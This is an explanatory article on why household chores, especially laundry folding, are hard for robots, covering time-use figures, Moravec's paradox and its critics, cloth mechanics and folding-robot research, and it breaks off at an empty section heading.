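# Why Housework Is Hard to Automate: Robot Dexterity, Cleaning and Folding Clothes

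## What is claimed about housework, and what machines already do

Housework is the mostly unpaid work of keeping a home running: cooking, washing up, cleaning floors and surfaces, washing clothes and tidying up. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explains the "third party criterion" that statisticians use to distinguish housework from leisure. An activity counts as domestic work if the household could pay someone else to do it or buy a substitute, which is true of cooking dinner but not of eating it.

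Machines have been taking over parts of housework for a century. In Britain, the time people spend on cooking, cleaning and laundry fell dramatically between the 1920s and the 2000s as households bought appliances, though Lehdonvirta and colleagues add that habits changed too. Much of the remaining work is handling objects, such as picking clothes up off the floor, scraping plates and folding shirts. Software now does a good deal of skilled mental work, including programming and mathematics. From these two facts, one might claim that household chores will be among the last jobs people hand over to machines.

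### Three versions of the claim

A sensible standard for handing a chore over to a machine is that the machine does the whole chore without human help, in an ordinary home that nobody has rearranged for it, and well enough that the household does not redo the work. Even by this standard, "last" can mean at least three things.

One version of the claim concerns feasibility, meaning whether a machine could do the task at all. It holds that housework will be the last kind of work machines become able to do. A single kind of work that took them longer would refute this, and there are candidates. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, graded tasks on a five-step scale from early research to commercial use. In February 2026 they judged laundry folding and tidying to be the household tasks closest to real-world use. They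 put flat-pack furniture assembly on the bottom step. The best demonstration they found was a robot that positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. Building sites also looked hard to them because the sites change from day to day. Robots may well be able to fold laundry, then, before they can do a fair amount of other manual work. The chores also differ from one another. Of the six household tasks in the review, cooking had the widest gap between what robots had demonstrated and the full job.

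A second version concerns adoption, or whether people actually use a machine for the task. A robot that folds clothes competently might still be absent from most homes twenty years later because it costs too much or takes up too much space. Dishwashers work, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite figures showing that only 25 per cent of Japanese households owned one in 2014, and 41 per cent of British households in 2011. Tumble dryers never became common in Japan either. They suggest that smaller homes may explain part of the difference, along with the generally lower cost of women's labour, which weakens the case for buying a bulky machine. On this version, chores could be automated last even if the engineering turned out to be easy, and a working robot in a laboratory would not refute the claim.

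The remaining, much more modest version is that machines will take on chores later than they take on most mental work. Under this version, the delay could be three years or thirty, and plenty of other physical work could take longer still. This fits Moravec's paradox, an old observation in robotics that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines.

AI is improving quickly at mental work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In METR's original measurements the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving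 rapidly* and found some abilities still improving exponentially. The exact lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time hardly changed. Models' judgement also lags behind. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful. But the gains have continued on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer automatically.

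### How much work there is

The most recent detailed figures come from the United States, where 81 per cent of people aged 15 and over did some household activity on an average day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The average for everyone, including those who did none, was just under two hours. The Census Bureau conducts the survey, and its interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people to ask how they had spent the previous day. Six weeks of diaries are missing from the autumn, when the federal government shut down, and the published estimates give extra weight to diaries from later in the quarter to compensate.

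The two-hour figure overstates what a domestic robot could save, because it also covers gardening, pets, car repairs and paperwork. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, the average person spent about 20 minutes a day on interior cleaning, 10 on laundry, 9 on clearing up the kitchen and 2 on putting household items away. Together, these took about 41 minutes a day, or roughly 250 hours a year, a little over a fifth of the time the average person spent at work. Preparing food and drink took another 34 minutes a day.

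On average, women spent about 16 minutes a day on laundry and men about 4. The gap was proportionally smaller for household activities as a whole, at 2.4 hours for women and 1.6 for men. Other countries define housework differently, but the amounts are large there too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that British people aged 15 to 64 spend about 43 per cent of all their work and study time on unpaid domestic work, including looking after children and elderly relatives.

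Some households pay someone else to do the work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, estimates that 80 million people were domestic workers in 2025, up from 75.6 million in 2019, according to Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026). Women make up 77.2 per cent of them. Many look after children or older people as well as cleaning and cooking, so the figure covers more than chores and is only a rough check on how far automation has gone. Domestic workers' share of world employment held steady at around 2.2 per cent over those six years, and their numbers rose mostly because employment grew generally. Any fall in demand for paid household help caused by cleaning robots is too small to show up in the global total.

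### One load of laundry

The washing machine is the obvious counterexample to the claim that housework is hard to automate. Following a single load from the bedroom floor back to the drawer helps show how much of the work it automated.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it, with a washer and dryer in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Finding clothes on floors, chairs and in baskets, and carrying them | Person |
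| Sort | Separating colours and fabrics, reading labels, emptying pockets | Person |
| Load | Untangling items, filling the drum, adding detergent, choosing a programme | Person |
| Wash | Soaking, tumbling, rinsing, spinning | Machine |
| Dry | Tumbling in warm air | Machine, once a person has moved the wet load |
| Fold | Finding shoulders and hems, turning sleeves the right way out, flattening, folding | Person |
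| Put away | Carrying piles to the right room, opening drawers, making space | Person |

Washing by hand was the heaviest step of laundry, because it meant hauling water, scrubbing and wringing. The washing machine was an important invention because it took over that effort, but people still had to handle the clothes. Soapy water and tumbling clean a shirt whether it is flat, crumpled or inside out, so the machine doesn't need to detect where the sleeves are. A folding machine can't ignore the shape of the clothes in this way, because folding consists of getting the cloth into a particular shape.

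The time-use figures are consistent with this. On a given day in 2025, about 16 per cent of Americans did laundry, and those who did spent just over an hour on it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The survey records only a person's main activity, so time spent watching television while the machine runs is counted as watching television. Most of that hour is presumably spent sorting, loading, hanging, folding and carrying.

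Dishwashers also do only part of the job. Their jets of hot water clean whatever they reach, but a person first has to scrape the plates, stand each one in a slot and leave out the wooden spoons, then put everything back in the cupboards after the wash.

In October 2026, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University went through much the same list in an article for The Conversation, *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, and concluded that no robot system could reliably manage the whole process. He wrote that folding alone remained difficult because clothes vary so much in shape, size, material and creasing. A shirt may be inside out or have one sleeve trapped under another garment, and when a robot lifts one corner, the rest of the cloth moves.

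### Why the robot vacuum works

Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that manufacturers make and sell more domestic robots, chiefly vacuums and mops, than any other kind of robot. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion, and they see the popularity of such limited machines as a sign of strong demand for more capable ones.

A robot vacuum succeeds because it hardly has to handle objects. Three numbers describe where it is, two for its position on the floor and one for the direction it faces. It doesn't need to grasp the dirt, because suction and brushes collect whatever lies in its path. Its mistakes do little harm. If it bumps a chair leg, it turns, and if it misses a patch one day, it will probably cover it the next. Its slowness matters little when the owner is out. But it cannot clear the floor, so somebody has to pick up the socks,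 the charging cable and the toy bricks before it starts.

Balancing on two legs is a hard problem, but athletic robots benefit from a similar simplicity. Fung reports in The Conversation that at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The track was predictable and the finish line was fixed.

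Roboticists distinguish navigation, which is moving around among objects, from manipulation, which is moving or changing objects by physical contact. Vacuuming a floor is nearly all navigation, while picking up the socks is manipulation. Rivière and Denain considered this the main dividing line in robotics at the start of 2026, because navigating robots were already delivering food in several cities and carrying goods around warehouses, while most manipulation tasks remained in the laboratory.

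Some robots already handle varied objects commercially. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks goods out of storage pods and stows them in compartments at close to human speed, adjusting its grip for a book or a bag of sweets. But it works under easier conditions than a home would offer. It barely moves from its spot, people stay out of its work area, and it requests human help with items it can't handle. Amazon can also build a warehouse around its robots, whereas arranging a kitchen around one would itself involve a fair share of the housework.

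Housework requires dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects with controlled force and finger or gripper movement. The same pair of hands has to manage a wet wine glass, a full bin bag and a fitted sheet. Nobody can write out every necessary movement in advance, so developers now mostly train robots from examples. The training produces a policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Anthropic, an AI company that has tested how well its models can supervise robots, describes a newer family of policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements.

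The examples often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In Scientific American's interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household test tasks explains that somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the developers then train a model on the recordings. He had picked tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought robots would need a sense of force to do them. Robots using only cameras managed them within months, and he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what such machines could do. His experience is a reason for caution about the strongest version of the claim about housework. A worker elsewhere can also use teleoperation to do the chore itself, which may be a useful service but moves the labour out of the house without automating it.

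A robot that has learned to fold the towels in one laboratory may not be able to fold other laundry elsewhere. Transfer is the ability to perform a learned task with objects or in rooms that were absent from the training data. Rivière and Denain consider it the main bottleneck for useful robots, especially household robots, because nobody wants to retrain a machine after buying a new duvet or moving the sofa. In their review, only laundry folding and tidying had shown reasonable transfer to unfamiliar homes and objects. Transfer was essentially untested for the other household tasks, and they advise against assuming it from any demonstration that does not explicitly show it.

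## Why skills that feel easy may be hard for machines

Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. In his essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the key passages but rejects the idea.

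Moravec based the observation on the history of his own field. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs already did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

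He attributed the difference to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very good at both. Reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and believed it worked only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supported it. People overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it. They also overestimate their ability to reason, because until recently they had no competition. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. A computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989.

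Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he estimated that imitating a whole human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, but he thought a robot with only 5 billion might be programmable for almost any simple chore by 2010. Computers passed 5 billion long ago and people still fold laundry by hand, so a lack of computing power can't be the whole explanation.

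### The genome argument

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepted Moravec's evolutionary idea but thought it incomplete. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do, so a skill's age alone doesn't determine how hard it is for a machine. Erdil's alternative starts from how much information the brain and the genome can each hold.

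The brain has around 100 billion neurons, joined by about 100 trillion synapses. Erdil treats each synapse like a connection in an artificial neural network, with a strength that training adjusts. At one byte per synapse, the strengths would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at around 400 megabytes, but recording which of four letters is at each position takes two bits, so the raw figure is nearer 750 megabytes. On either figure, the brain's connections would hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, and people share a good part of the genome with plants, which have no brains.

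The genome therefore can't list the connections. It has room only for general features, such as the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts. Erdil concludes that evolution designed a system that can learn, and that the network is trained during each person's life, not by evolution.

He also estimates how much computation this training takes. If each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, roughly as many as one high-end AI chip. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so the total is 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI models of 2024 already used at least that much computation, and they learned from far more data than any person encounters. Erdil argues that they would have been superhuman if they had learned as efficiently as brains do, so the brain must have better methods for at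 least some tasks. It clearly lacks that advantage in others, since nobody can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

Erdil expects the brain's methods to be best for skills that are old and where being better helped an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it gave an animal little advantage if the rest of its species was bad at it. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is valuable but too recent.

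The arithmetic about the genome is convincing, but it doesn't explain why folding a shirt should be harder for machines than algebra, because the genome is too small to store the neural connections for either. The explanation depends on a separate claim, that evolution improved the old, vital skills most. That claim is plausible, but Erdil has no measurements for it, and he calls the whole picture speculative. He also assumes that these skills had a lot of room for improvement. If evolution had found the best design early on, the extra hundreds of millions of years would have made no difference.

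### Differences between people as a clue

Erdil thinks these skills feel easy because people vary little in them. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than their neighbour's, but one mathematician might well be ten times as productive as another. We tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best people are ahead of the rest, so chess looks harder than talking, and talking looks harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that people in general are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen is just much better than most.

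This suggests a rough way to predict automation. Among people who have had the same amount of training, the wider the gap between the typical person and the best, the sooner machines should take over the task. Erdil put four kinds of work on his early list:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
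- large parts of senior management, though he expected managers to keep their jobs for social and legal reasons

He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because it requires dexterity. He didn't think working in person was enough to protect a job, and gave teachers and pharmacists as examples. By the same reasoning, folding clothes and tidying should also take longer to automate.

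Variation between people has some obvious problems as a measure of how hard a skill is for machines. Almost all adults play noughts and crosses equally well because the game is easy, and a computer can play it perfectly. Practice also affects how much people vary. Everyone has been picking things up since infancy, while few people have spent as many hours on algebra, so it would be very hard to compare the two skills fairly at equal training time. Equally experienced surgeons presumably differ a good deal in skill, which by this measure should make surgery one of the earlier jobs to be automated, but Erdil lists it among the later ones. He does say that variation is only one signal among many.

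In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) turned Erdil's theory into scores for about 19,000 job tasks from a US government database. Three language models rated each task from 0 to 2 on four features: how much people vary at it, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has a better method than a neural network. Management, science and engineering scored as the most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. This matches Erdil's list well, which is unsurprising because the models were applying Erdil's criteria. Comparing the scores with a record of which tasks AI had actually taken over would test the theory. It could also show whether variation or data predicted automation better, since Schaal scored them separately.

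### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan first objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would measure how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for computers, then plot the results. He thinks the pattern seems obvious only because people remember half of the cases.

| | Easy for computers | Hard for computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring the brightness of an image, noughts and crosses | Playing football |
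| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

In Narayanan's view, Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on. Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, but these get little attention. Problems that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or deciphering lost scripts, are rarely discussed because there has been so little progress on them. Football interests researchers because they know it can be done but haven't yet got machines to do it, and web search interests companies because it is so useful. Anyone who looks only at football and web search will conclude that people and computers have opposite strengths.

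This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. It is weaker against Erdil's version, which concerns only skills that are old, valuable and complicated enough for evolution to have kept improving them. Noughts and crosses is none of these. But the narrower claim is harder to test, because somebody has to decide which skills qualify before seeing how well machines do at them. Folding a shirt, for example, could go in either group, because clothes are recent in evolutionary terms but reaching and gripping are ancient.

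Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks but failed outside a narrow set of rules. Narayanan suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without the common sense beneath it. He thinks the limits on AI reasoning may have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but no one can give a program instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments.

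Robotics may also lag behind AI partly because it gets less money and effort, as *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* argues.

### Vision, running and mathematics

Narayanan's most serious criticism is that the paradox has no predictive power, and his main example is computer vision. People used to cite vision as a typical hard problem. Then, around 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, dramatically improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but lacked the graphics chips to put them into practice. The same could happen in robotics, so Narayanan thinks the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who expects manual jobs to be safe.

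The order in which machines acquired skills also counts against an explanation based on evolutionary age alone. Sight is much older than language, yet machines became good at recognising objects about ten years before they could hold a fluent conversation. Erdil can explain this because he also expects tasks to be automated sooner when training data is plentiful, as photographs were, but that explanation relies on the supply of data rather than on evolution. Machine vision also isn't yet good enough for every purpose. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot policies, notes in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that machine perception still relies largely on captions and labels, which cover what people can easily put into words. A caption might identify a shirt, but it is unlikely to specify which layer of cloth a robot should pinch.

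Running also suggests that older skills aren't always harder for machines. Moravec's original examples were perception and mobility, and animals were moving around long before any of them had hands. Yet robots can now outrun people on a track, but still can't be relied on to tidy a bedroom. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever said that robots can become dexterous with a huge amount of training in simulation, but that learning a new skill quickly in the real world, as a person does, seems far out of reach. This may help explain the gap, because a bedroom full of clothes is much harder to simulate than a track. In fairness to Moravec, sprinting on a track is only a small part of mobility, which also includes skills such as a squirrel's ability to move along wet branches.

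Mathematics is the best evidence for Erdil's argument. In December 2024 he listed abstract mathematical reasoning among the skills he expected AI to master early. He thought the only obstacle was a shortage of good data, which companies could overcome by paying people to write some and generating the rest. A year later, Physical Intelligence remarked that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. AI has since moved on to open research problems. Erdil's kind of argument can therefore produce a correct prediction, and Narayanan's statement that AI reasoning in scientific research was "very much unsolved" quickly became dated.

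But we can't tell from mathematics alone why the prediction worked. Computers can check many mathematical answers, so Narayanan's point about instant feedback would also explain fast progress there. Law and management would be better tests because they are recent skills whose results are hard to check. Erdil's view would gain support if AI masters them about as quickly as it mastered mathematics, but if they lag well behind, feedback probably matters more than evolution.

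### Evolved skill or missing data

People who cite Moravec's paradox often combine two different explanations. One is that humans inherit exceptionally good methods for learning to see and move, so a machine with cruder methods needs far more experience to do as well. The other is that the machine's methods may be good enough, but hardly anyone has recorded what hands do. The internet is full of text and photographs but contains very little about the forces and finger movements involved in washing a pan.

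An article by Physical Intelligence first explains the paradox through evolution, then suggests that it is really about sparse data. The two explanations are easy to confuse because evolution helps to cause the shortage of data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, since everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words.

If housework is hard to automate because robots lack data, companies can pay for recordings, and progress depends mainly on money and time. Inventing better learning methods, if those are what robots lack, is much harder to schedule.

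Physical Intelligence tested robots on the roboticist Benjie Holson's household tasks, which include the ones with the key and the peanut butter. The company took a model already trained on a wide range of robot data and trained it further on examples of each task, using under nine hours of examples for most tasks. On average, the robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts. The company gave the same extra training to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robot data. That model never completed a task, and on average it got 9 per cent of the way through.

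Earlier experience with robots evidently made a very large difference, which supports the missing-data explanation but doesn't rule out the evolutionary one. The earlier training may be a slow and expensive substitute for what a child inherits, and 52 per cent is still far below what a person would manage with a key.

Sutskever thinks there is a strong case that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and coding more efficiently and robustly than AI models do, and evolution can't have prepared them for coding. He takes this as a sign that people may be better learners in general. If so, the human advantage isn't specific to physical skills, and machines have been slower to master chores for some other reason. A lack of data is the obvious candidate.

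Researchers could separate the explanations, inherited skill and missing data, by comparing how much practice people and machines need to learn tasks that are new to both. If a machine needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn an unfamiliar knot, but only ten times as much to learn a newly invented board game, that would suggest people have an inherited advantage with their hands. If the two ratios were similar, missing data would better explain why robots are behind.

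Robot training will provide a rougher test of whether robots are clumsy because they lack data. A five-year-old has been awake for roughly 20,000 hours. If developers train robots on many times that much varied experience and the robots are still clumsier than a five-year-old in an unfamiliar kitchen, a shortage of data will look like a weak explanation. The comparison has to allow for the quality of the data, because a child feels what it touches and many robot recordings contain only images and arm positions.

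Evolutionary arguments may already be outdated for forecasting when some chores will be automated. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that reasoning from the brain is most useful for tasks that AI can't do at all, or does very poorly. Once machines have reached some minimal competence, he thinks extrapolating from their recent progress is often more reliable. Robots have arguably reached that point in folding laundry, so their rate of improvement should now count for more in forecasts than the long evolutionary history of hands.

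Some failures have simpler causes. Holson's hardest laundry task was to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt it, because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

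## Why cloth is hard to fold

Even a gripper slim enough to fit inside a sleeve has to reach the right part of the shirt first, which is much harder than reaching for a mug. Six numbers describe a mug's placement exactly, three for its position and three for its orientation. Roboticists call these its degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to describe an object's position or shape. Once a robot has estimated all six, it can work out where the handle is, and the handle stays in the same place on the mug when the robot picks it up.

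A shirt is a deformable object, one that changes shape when someone handles it. Recording the position of every point in a 50 by 50 grid on the fabric takes 7,500 numbers, three for each of the 2,500 points. The points aren't fully independent, because most cloth stretches only a little, which keeps neighbouring points about the same distance apart. But cloth bends so easily that it can still take an enormous number of shapes. *Unfolding the Literature* (Longhini, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that cloth therefore breaks the usual assumptions in robotics that objects are rigid, move in known ways and can be described with a few numbers.

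In practice, researchers use far fewer points. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) describes a system that represents a cloth 38 centimetres square with 64 points. To make even that manageable, the system assumes the cloth bends in only one direction, as a sheet of paper does when it curls. This assumption is reasonable for a flat napkin but not for a T-shirt at the bottom of a laundry basket.

Cloth is hard for robots to fold because of the many ways it can crumple and the variety of clothes, not because of the fabric itself, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist David Held says in Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*. A person can find a shirt's collar in almost any heap, but developers often train robots on pictures of clothes lying flat.

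### Hidden layers, friction and growing errors

A camera above a crumpled shirt sees only the top layer of cloth. Roboticists call this self-occlusion, because the shirt hides parts of itself. A sleeve missing from the picture might be underneath the shirt or inside it, and the robot would need a different movement in each case. *ClothCast* (2026), which is about predicting hidden cloth, uses simulated images whose training data include, for each pixel, up to five layers beneath the visible one that a real camera could not record. The 64-point system estimates what is hidden by comparing the length of cloth in view with the cloth's known length.

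Friction also holds layers of cloth together until the sideways pull on one of them exceeds the coefficient of friction multiplied by the force pressing them together. *FoldNet++* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of simulated T-shirt folding, sets the average coefficient at 1.0 between layers of cloth and 0.5 between cloth and table. Suppose two layers, each of weight W, are lying on the table and a robot pulls the top one sideways. The top layer slides over the bottom one if the pull exceeds 1.0 × W, and both layers slide across the table together if it exceeds 0.5 × 2W, which is the same force. A slight difference in the fabric or the table could therefore determine whether the robot straightens a sleeve or drags the whole shirt along.

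As a shirt moves, parts of it collide with each other. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of physics simulation, calls these collisions the persistent difficulty with cloth because the number of contacts can vary so much from one moment to the next.

Small errors also grow. Folding mirrors the cloth across the fold line, which doubles any error in the line's angle, and the next fold starts from that crooked shape. If a robot folds in the side of a 60-centimetre-long shirt along a line that is 3 degrees off, the folded edge will be 6 degrees off, or about 6 centimetres out of place at the far end.

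When a robot moves cloth quickly, the cloth can end up in different places even if the robot repeats the same movement. Dadgostar, Alenyà and Borràs (2026), in *Same Action, Different Outcome*, had robot arms repeat identical movements about ten times each with thick wool, light satin and very light chiffon. In one task, an arm took one corner and swung half of the cloth onto the other half. The corner in the gripper stopped in the same place to within a millimetre. The free corner's landing points were 7 to 12 millimetres apart on average with the wool, but 55 to 118 millimetres apart with the lighter fabrics.

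Likely causes of the scatter between repeats include air turbulence, small differences in grip and wrinkles from earlier handling. The type of cloth explained 61 per cent of the differences in scatter between set-ups, while speed explained only 6 per cent, so Held's remark about fabric doesn't really hold for fast movements. In two tasks the researchers regripped the cloth before each repeat, which made little difference to the scatter, so the grip was apparently a smaller source of error than the cloth. Most laundry-folding robots avoid some of these problems by moving slowly.

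### One T-shirt, from heap to stack

Suppose a robot with two arms has to fold a T-shirt that is lying in a crumpled heap.

The robot first has to pick up the shirt, preferably without grabbing several layers at once. Grippers can't easily pinch only the top layer, so Chen and colleagues assume that a closing gripper grabs all the cloth within 2 centimetres of its target. They count a spot as usable only if all of that cloth would lie within 8 centimetres of it when the shirt is flat. The typical mistake is to grab two parts that lie far apart on a flat shirt, such as both sleeves, which makes the shirt hard to spread out.

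Next, the robot has to find an edge or a shoulder. *Bringing Clothing into Desired Configurations with Limited Perception* (Cusumano-Towner, Singh and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that used gravity for this. It held a garment up in one gripper, grasped the lowest-hanging point with the other, released the first gripper and repeated the process. After two or three rounds, it was holding the garment at one of only a few possible points, which for trousers was usually the hem of a leg. The robot then measured how far the garment hung down and compared its outline with simulated outlines to work out what it was holding. Such methods can fail when a garment is in an unexpected state. According to Michigan Public (2015), a robot from the same laboratory could still fail with a bundled-up sock or an inside-out baby's onesie.

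Many robots spread the shirt by flinging it, much as people shake out a sheet. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that lifts the shirt by two points and pulls until its force sensors register enough tension. It then swings the shirt forwards and backwards while lowering it to the table. Most of its failed grasps happened during the pull, when the cloth slipped out of a gripper, which can leave the shirt much more crumpled than before.

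A fling often leaves wrinkles, so the robot has to flatten the shirt. It moves corners and sleeves into place one at a time, or drags the shirt so that friction with the table straightens any fabric caught underneath. The robot can stop too early, because a shirt can be spread to nearly its full area and still have a wrinkle or a tucked corner that will spoil the folds. Avigal and colleagues therefore trained their network to detect smoothness separately from coverage. They trained it on a T-shirt, and it couldn't recognise a flat towel as smooth until they added 20 pictures of towels.

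In FoldNet++, the robot now folds one side of the shirt to the middle, then the other, and then folds the shirt end to end. Between folds, it drags the shirt across the table to keep the next part within reach. The cloth may crumple or land crooked as it moves. Avigal and colleagues also tried the "two-second" fold, a popular trick for folding T-shirts. It was faster when it worked, but it failed in nearly half the trials because it depended on the shirt lying at the right angle.

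After folding a shirt, the robot still has to smooth it and then lift it onto a stack. A gripper that moves sideways while pressing may pull the top layer out of line, and little besides friction keeps the folds closed during the lift. Avigal et al. and Chen et al. judged their robots on the folded shirt alone, so their success rates don't cover stacking.

### Scoring a fold

Researchers often score a fold by its "intersection over union", which is the area where the two halves overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect fold scores 1.

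For example, a cloth of 20 by 30 centimetres folds into two halves of 20 by 15 centimetres, or 300 square centimetres each. If the top half lands 2 centimetres too far to one side, the halves overlap by 18 by 15 centimetres, or 270 square centimetres, and together cover 300 + 300 − 270 = 330 square centimetres. The score is 270 ÷ 330, or about 0.82. The top half would have to land more than 8 centimetres to one side to score only 0.41. The score measures how well the halves line up, so a wrinkled fold with matching edges could still score highly.

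In pick-and-place folding, a robot grips one point on the cloth and moves it to another along a path fixed in advance. The robot can't adjust the path if the cloth turns out to be limper or stretchier than expected. *AdaFold* (Longhini, Welle and colleagues, 2024) tested a basic form of this method, which scored 0.41.

AdaFold adjusts the robot's path during the fold. Before the robot moves, the software labels which half of the cloth should end up on top and which should stay underneath. It then tracks both halves with two cameras. At each step, it generates 100 possible paths and uses a learned model of cloth to predict how well the halves would line up at the end of each. It combines the paths into one plan, giving the best ones the most weight. The robot carries out only the first movement of the plan before the software checks the cloth again and makes a new plan.

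| Cloth | Fixed path | AdaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, same cloth as in training | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Simulated, ten varied cloths | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Real knitted cotton | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Real knitted wool | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Real plain-woven cotton | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Replanning the path and labelling the halves of the cloth were both important. In simulation, AdaFold scored 0.53 when it planned only once at the start, and 0.57 when it replanned at every step without the labels.

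The scores of 0.41 and 0.83 quoted in Knowable Magazine come from simulation, which the magazine doesn't mention. AdaFold's advantage on real cloth was smaller, though it beat the fixed path on all five similar-sized cloths in the main real-world test. Fabric also made a large difference. With the same fixed path, a piece of knitted cotton scored 0.53 and a woven piece of the same size scored 0.75. Woven fabrics are generally firmer and less stretchy than knitted ones, which may help them keep their shape as the robot folds them. All of these tests were much easier than doing laundry, because each cloth started flat on a table with the robot already holding it.

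### From towels to T-shirts

In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a prototype robot from the company Willow Garage to take unfamiliar towels from a pile and fold them. It was the first robot to do this reliably, succeeding in all 50 trials according to *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels (w/ Video)* (2010), a university press release. The robot turned each towel in front of its cameras until it found two neighbouring corners. It then folded the towel on a flat surface, smoothing it after each fold, and stacked it. Engineers could already use standard factory methods to fold a towel from a known starting position, so the hard part was getting it from the pile into that position.

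The robot took 20 minutes per towel at first, but the team eventually cut this to a minute and a half, Michigan Public reported. Most of the early delay came from finding corners. *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011), another Berkeley press release, explains that comparing two camera images took only two or three seconds, but the robot had to examine the towel from many angles. It might need five minutes to find one corner, then had to start again for the next. The team switched to the lowest-hanging-point method because it needed much less image processing.

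By 2022, Avigal and colleagues' system, SpeedFolding, could fold 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with 3 to 6 for earlier systems. It learned from 4,300 actions with a single T-shirt, some labelled by people and others tried by the robot itself. It folded that T-shirt in 14 of 15 attempts (93 per cent), taking under two minutes on average, but the researchers excluded attempts that ended early because of an error in planning the arms' movements. With a T-shirt of a different colour and stiffness, the success rate fell to 80 per cent and the average time rose to 141 seconds.

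People still fold clothes considerably faster than SpeedFolding. Michigan Public (2022) cites a dry cleaner's estimate that folding an average load takes about 20 minutes. SpeedFolding would fold 10 to 13 garments in that time.

### Laundroid and FoldiMate

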